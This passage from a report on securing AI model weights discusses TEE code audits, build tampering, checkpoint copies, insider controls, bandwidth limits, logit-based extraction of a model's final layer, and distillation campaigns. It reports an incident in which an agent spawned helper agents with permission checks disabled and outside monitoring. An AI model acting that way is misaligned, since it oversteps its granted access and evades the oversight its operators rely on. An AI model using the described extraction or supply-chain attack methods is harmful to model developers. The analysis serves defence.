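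Slower copying is also only a modest obstacle, because the weights may stay in memory for weeks. At the measured rates, copying one GPU's 125 GB share would take over 20 minutes instead of about two.

Jain and colleagues describe CloakLM's goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy" and accept that determined attackers may eventually find a way around it. The system also depends on the host's operating system, hypervisor and firmware being trustworthy. Anyone who can read the GPU's address table can put the pieces back in order, and rearranging memory in software alone cannot prevent that.

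This assumption rules out CloakLM as the main defence on a customer's premises, where the customer controls the host. It is more useful as an addition to confidential computing in a guarded data centre, because NVIDIA's confidential mode may leave weights unencrypted in HBM and shuffling would make a raw copy harder to use. It does not protect against a forged attestation, because a thief who gets the data key that way can decrypt the original file, in which all the tensors are still labelled and in order.

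## Theft through authorised software, people and interfaces

A thief may be able to get the weights without breaking the encryption or the hardware, from a flawed program that the developer has approved, an unencrypted copy elsewhere, or an employee whose job involves handling them. The thief can also learn about the model from its answers, which the service has to give its users.

### What approving a program does not prove

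A program that can export decrypted weights may still be on the approved list, because a measurement does not show whether the program is safe. In his article for the Agentic AI Foundation, Siddique therefore wants approved software reviewed for any path that could export weights or keys.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer and the company hosting the servers jointly own the program's source code, or publish it so that customers can audit it too. The reviewers have to confirm that the program uses the weights only as inference requires.

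This is manageable for a small loader, but a server for a large language model also needs an operating system, a GPU driver and usually a library such as PyTorch. A flaw in any of them could expose the weights. At 200 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to read a million lines. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines, though a server uses only some of them, and inference software may change before the review is finished.

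Reviewers are more likely to notice an export function than a small mistake in code that reads incoming data. The host handles all traffic in and out of the TEE, so it can send malformed replies when the loader looks up an internet address or contacts the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a mistake in the code that reads these replies could let an attacker take over the program inside the TEE. AI systems can now do much of the reviewing, but thieves can use the same systems to search published code for flaws.

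### From source code to the running program

The program on the server may differ from the source code that the reviewers read. Building the program usually involves compiling the code, putting it in a container with the other files it needs, and packaging the container for the TEE. An intruder on the build machine could add code at any of these steps. If the developer then measured and approved the result, the approved list would contain the intruder's version.

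A reproducible build helps detect this, because the developer and the host can each build the program and compare the results. All three steps have to be reproducible, because a match after compiling does not rule out later additions to the container. If the build is not reproducible, the parties can examine the finished program with binary-analysis tools, but this takes more skill and leaves more room for error.

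If the developer and the host download the same tampered compiler, it may insert the same malicious code into both builds, which would still match. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk by Jean-Philippe Aumasson and Luis Merino, who showed that build tools for Intel SGX came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. Someone with access to the network could have replaced the tools during the download. A reproducible build also keeps any flaw in the source code.

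The developer can reduce the code by starting with an empty container and adding only the libraries the loader needs. This makes auditing easier and leaves fewer places for a flaw. But the operating system and the software that runs the model have to stay, and they are probably the largest parts. The settings also need checking. In one Amazon system, a separate file lists the outside services that the TEE may contact, and an overly broad list could let a compromised program send the weights out.

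For its highest security level, RAND also recommended a team of experts who look for unknown flaws in all the components that protect the weights. Such a team might find flaws that an ordinary audit misses, but it could never show that none remain.

### Copies outside the scheme

Encrypted delivery starts once the model is finished. During training, the weights are normally in plaintext on the training machines, and the training software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the unfinished model that lets training resume after a crash. A 90-day run that saves one every six hours leaves 360 checkpoints unless somebody deletes the old ones. The last few may be almost as capable as the finished model.

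Staff create more copies of the model after training, when they fine-tune it, test it for dangerous abilities, make smaller versions and study how it works. Backup systems may keep any of these copies for years. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention this risk but don't address it in their design.

A popular model also has to run in several places at once. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6 as available directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Each location gives a thief another chance to find a badly protected copy.

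Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to deal with the copies made before delivery. The easier is to secure the training and encryption machines as well as possible, then destroy the plaintext weights as soon as the encrypted version is ready. The more thorough is to train and finish the model inside a TEE, so that even the developer's staff never have direct access to the weights.

A developer that wanted to keep the weights encrypted from the end of training onward, without training in a TEE, would need to do at least the following:

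- make the last training job save the finished weights only in encrypted form
- find and destroy the plaintext checkpoints, including those in backups and on research machines
- run every later job that needs the weights, such as fine-tuning or safety testing, in an attested environment that encrypts whatever it saves
- back up the encrypted weights and the data key in separate places.

Research is the hardest part to fit into this arrangement, because researchers may change their code several times a day and want to examine individual weights. Reviewing each new program slows the research, but if the developer approves them automatically, the approved list offers little protection. A compromise is to let researchers send experiments to a protected cluster and get back only the results. This is close to RAND's SL3 rule that staff should reach the weights only through interfaces that resist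 copying.

Losing the data key would also become a serious danger, because a developer with no plaintext copy would lose a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Managers may therefore be tempted to keep an unencrypted backup. A safer precaution is to split a backup of the key among, say, five people so that any three can reconstruct it.

### Employees with legitimate access

Some employees need access to the weights to do their jobs, and encryption cannot distinguish an honest employee from one who is stealing. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes the security measures the company introduced in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 was a higher tier of safeguards in Anthropic's safety policy, with more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for governments.

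One of these controls is two-person approval. Anthropic explains in its full report on the measures that an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's permission at the time of the request, which expires automatically. The company also allowed only approved software on employees' computers, required cryptographic signatures on changes to its most sensitive code, and set up decoy systems to attract intruders. It had 5.2 percent of its staff working in security or closely related jobs.

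By February 2026, Anthropic had listed ten main controls for its model weights. Staff with powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. The company's systems reject sensitive requests from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials. They also block writing weights to storage outside the protected area.

These measures make it much harder for an outsider to use a stolen account, but they are weaker against employees. Anthropic says its ASL-3 protections do not cover "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. This definition appears to include everyone who can use the two-person procedure.

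Two-person approval is still useful against such employees, because a thief has to deceive or recruit a colleague and leaves a record of the request. But an employee with a good reason for access will get it, and approval doesn't control what he does next. The developer also has to restrict what the employee can copy and where he can send it.

Anthropic's February report also excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, and about ten other groups with similar resources. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's next report, indicates that little had changed six months later. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not stop such attackers and said no other frontier developer could either. It again listed ten controls but redacted its caveats on six without identifying which, so outsiders can't judge how well the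 controls work.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry protect their models against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4. This is a sensible goal, since senior managers may be able to change the rules or pressure the people who enforce them, but it is stricter than anything Anthropic reports having achieved.

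Employees can also pass on their access to AI agents. The August commentary describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started helper agents with their permission checks turned off, and automatic monitoring covered none of them. Anthropic found out only because one of the helpers deleted many jobs, probably by mistake. The commentary does not mention any access to weights, but the incident is still worrying because an agent that quietly copied files would have attracted less attention. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very probably have prevented the agents from bypassing the checks, but its monitoring still does not cover all use of sensitive clusters.

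### Limiting how fast data can leave

Limiting the speed of outgoing data gives the developer time to catch a thief who already has access to the weights. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it at 1 gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds.

| Limit on outgoing data | The whole model (1 TB) | RAND's cautious estimate of what a thief needs (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
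| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 9.3 days |

A thief could copy the weights overnight at 1 Gbit/s, while staff were away, but would have to avoid detection for days or months at 1 Mbit/s.

Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" in 2025. It expected to lower them until even a thief who had already broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out before somebody noticed. In its full report, Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep the weights on completely isolated networks. By February 2026, it was describing the limits more modestly, as making the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Neither document gives the actual speeds.

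A service that produces only text can work with a very low bandwidth limit. A token is about four bytes, so 1 Mbit/s is enough for roughly 30,000 tokens a second, or about 600 conversations at 50 tokens a second. Training and research need far more. Moving a 1 TB checkpoint to another data centre at that speed would take three months, so the developer has to make exceptions, and a thief will look for them. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions to its controls among its next steps.

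The limit also has to apply to the whole service. If each of the 100 servers in the running example had its own limit of 1 Mbit/s, an intruder who controlled all of them could collect the complete model in 22 hours. A network limit also can't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so the developer still needs guards and locked racks.

### Recovering weights from answers

A user with access only to a model's interface can sometimes work out a small part of its weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. This layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next token. The recovery was exact, apart from mathematical transformations that do not affect the model's behaviour.

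The attack also revealed the *hidden dimension*, the number of internal values the model uses to represent each token. It was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The researchers determined the exact hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo too, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

This was the first attack to extract precise information of this kind from commercial language models, but it left nearly all the weights secret. If the trillion-parameter model in the running example had a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 16,000, its final layer would have 1.6 billion weights, or 0.16 percent of the total. A thief could not run the model with those alone, but he would learn something about its size and design that the developer may have wanted to hide.

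### Training an imitation

Distillation, the training of a new model on another model's answers, has turned out to be a bigger problem for developers than partial extraction.

An early example involved embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for use in search. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes how researchers imitated commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere by training BERT, a small language model that anyone can download, on the commercial models' outputs. The imitations were accurate and cheap to make. However, an embedding model has only one narrow job, so it is probably much easier to imitate than a general chatbot.

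By 2026, US companies and officials were accusing Chinese competitors of doing this to frontier models on a very large scale. Early that year, OpenAI and Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and other firms based in China were responsible for distillation attacks on their models, according to Axios's *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House repeated the accusation in an April memo. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*.

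In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory with more detail, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used ordinary interfaces, cloud providers and a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations", which help them get around regional restrictions and make their requests harder to trace.

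Some details in the advisory seem unreliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, while R1 came out early that year. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later updates, but the advisory's dates cannot be right. The error doesn't refute the general accusation, which matches earlier reports from OpenAI and Anthropic.

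Limits on outgoing data do little to stop distillation. A billion tokens of text take up about 4 GB, 1/250 the size of the weights in the running example, and the text leaves as answers to what look like ordinary customers.

### Making distillation harder

The most useful material for an imitator is the model's *reasoning trace*, the working it produces before its final answer. Developers often hide these traces or show only a summary. Townsend reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (October 2026) that security researchers at Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations. The flaw let them move reasoning traces from one model to another, which Xint said could make distillation cheaper.

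Anthropic has summarised its models' reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company has also begun rewriting some of the text that Claude Fable 5 produces between actions when it works as an agent. A smaller model replaces passages of 50 to 500 tokens with shorter paraphrases, so that an imitator learns less from them.

Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on the resulting transcripts. The defences made the transcripts clearly less useful for improving coding and cyberattack skills, but the results for biology were mixed. The company describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them.

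The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies look for unusual account activity and share what they find, because a campaign spread over several providers may look harmless to each one. They also suggest that companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. A company that mistakes an honest, busy customer for a distiller would then be deliberately giving that customer worse answers.

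### Why an imitation is not a copy

Distillation and weight theft both help a competitor catch up, but the thief gets different things.

| | Stolen weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief gets | The original model | A different model that has learned some of its behaviour |
| Main cost | Carrying out the theft | Buying the answers and training another model |
| Abilities that the interface blocks | Available once the thief removes the safeguards | Mostly absent from the answers he collects |
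| When the developer closes the route | The thief keeps the whole model | The imitator keeps what he has learned but gets no new answers |
| Effect of encrypting the weights | Can prevent the theft | None |

Imitators still need a capable model of their own to train, and they can learn only from the answers they receive. According to Axios, White House official Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last. Companies that depend on distillation could fall behind as detection improves, but the campaigns described in the advisory had gone on for well over a year despite the developers' efforts to block them.

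Either kind of theft can destroy a developer's commercial lead for a fraction of what the developer spent. The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the value of the data that the company allegedly got through distillation.

Both can also give powerful abilities to someone who has no obligation to keep the original safeguards. Blocking dangerous answers at the interface reduces this risk for distillation but doesn't remove it, because a model that has learned general scientific or programming skills may be able to apply them to harmful tasks. An imitation can also help someone attack the original. *Can't Hide Behind the API* describes how an attacker could use an imitation of a search model to design text that the original would rank too highly.

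Better defences against distillation could make stealing the weights more attractive. According to the August commentary, Anthropic gives this as one reason why protecting the weights will get harder: as developers check their customers more carefully and make answers less useful for training, the weights become more valuable to anyone who wants the model without those restrictions.

### Reported thefts

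In the two leaks of complete models that RAND cited, the weights got out through people who had received them legitimately. Meta gave LLaMA's weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. A model from the French company Mistral appeared online in January 2024, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked a version with rounded weights.

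| Case | Route | What the person obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | A recipient of the files shared them | Complete weights |
| Mistral, 2024 | An employee of a customer shared them | Complete weights, rounded to save space |
| Google, indictment in 2024 | An employee allegedly took confidential material | AI trade secrets |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Contractors at suppliers obtained an access key for the interface | Use of its models, but no weights |
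| Distillation campaigns, from late 2024 | Companies allegedly queried models in bulk | Answers |

Insiders may also take valuable things other than weights. In the Google case, for example, the US Justice Department accused a former software engineer of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios.

The Anthropic incident gave outsiders access to a restricted model without giving them a copy. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labelling companies got the key by exploiting a flaw in a data-collection platform. They had access to models including Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if the contractors had taken the weights.

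The Mistral and LLaMA leaks did not require breaking a cipher or attacking a chip. Encryption for authorised hardware might have prevented the Mistral leak, because an employee who only copied the files would have obtained ciphertext. It would have been less suitable for LLaMA, because Meta wanted researchers to be able to study and modify the model.

These cases became public because somebody posted the weights, prosecutors brought charges or a company disclosed what had happened. A government that stole a frontier model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might never notice it. The short list of known cases is therefore weak evidence about how often such thefts happen.
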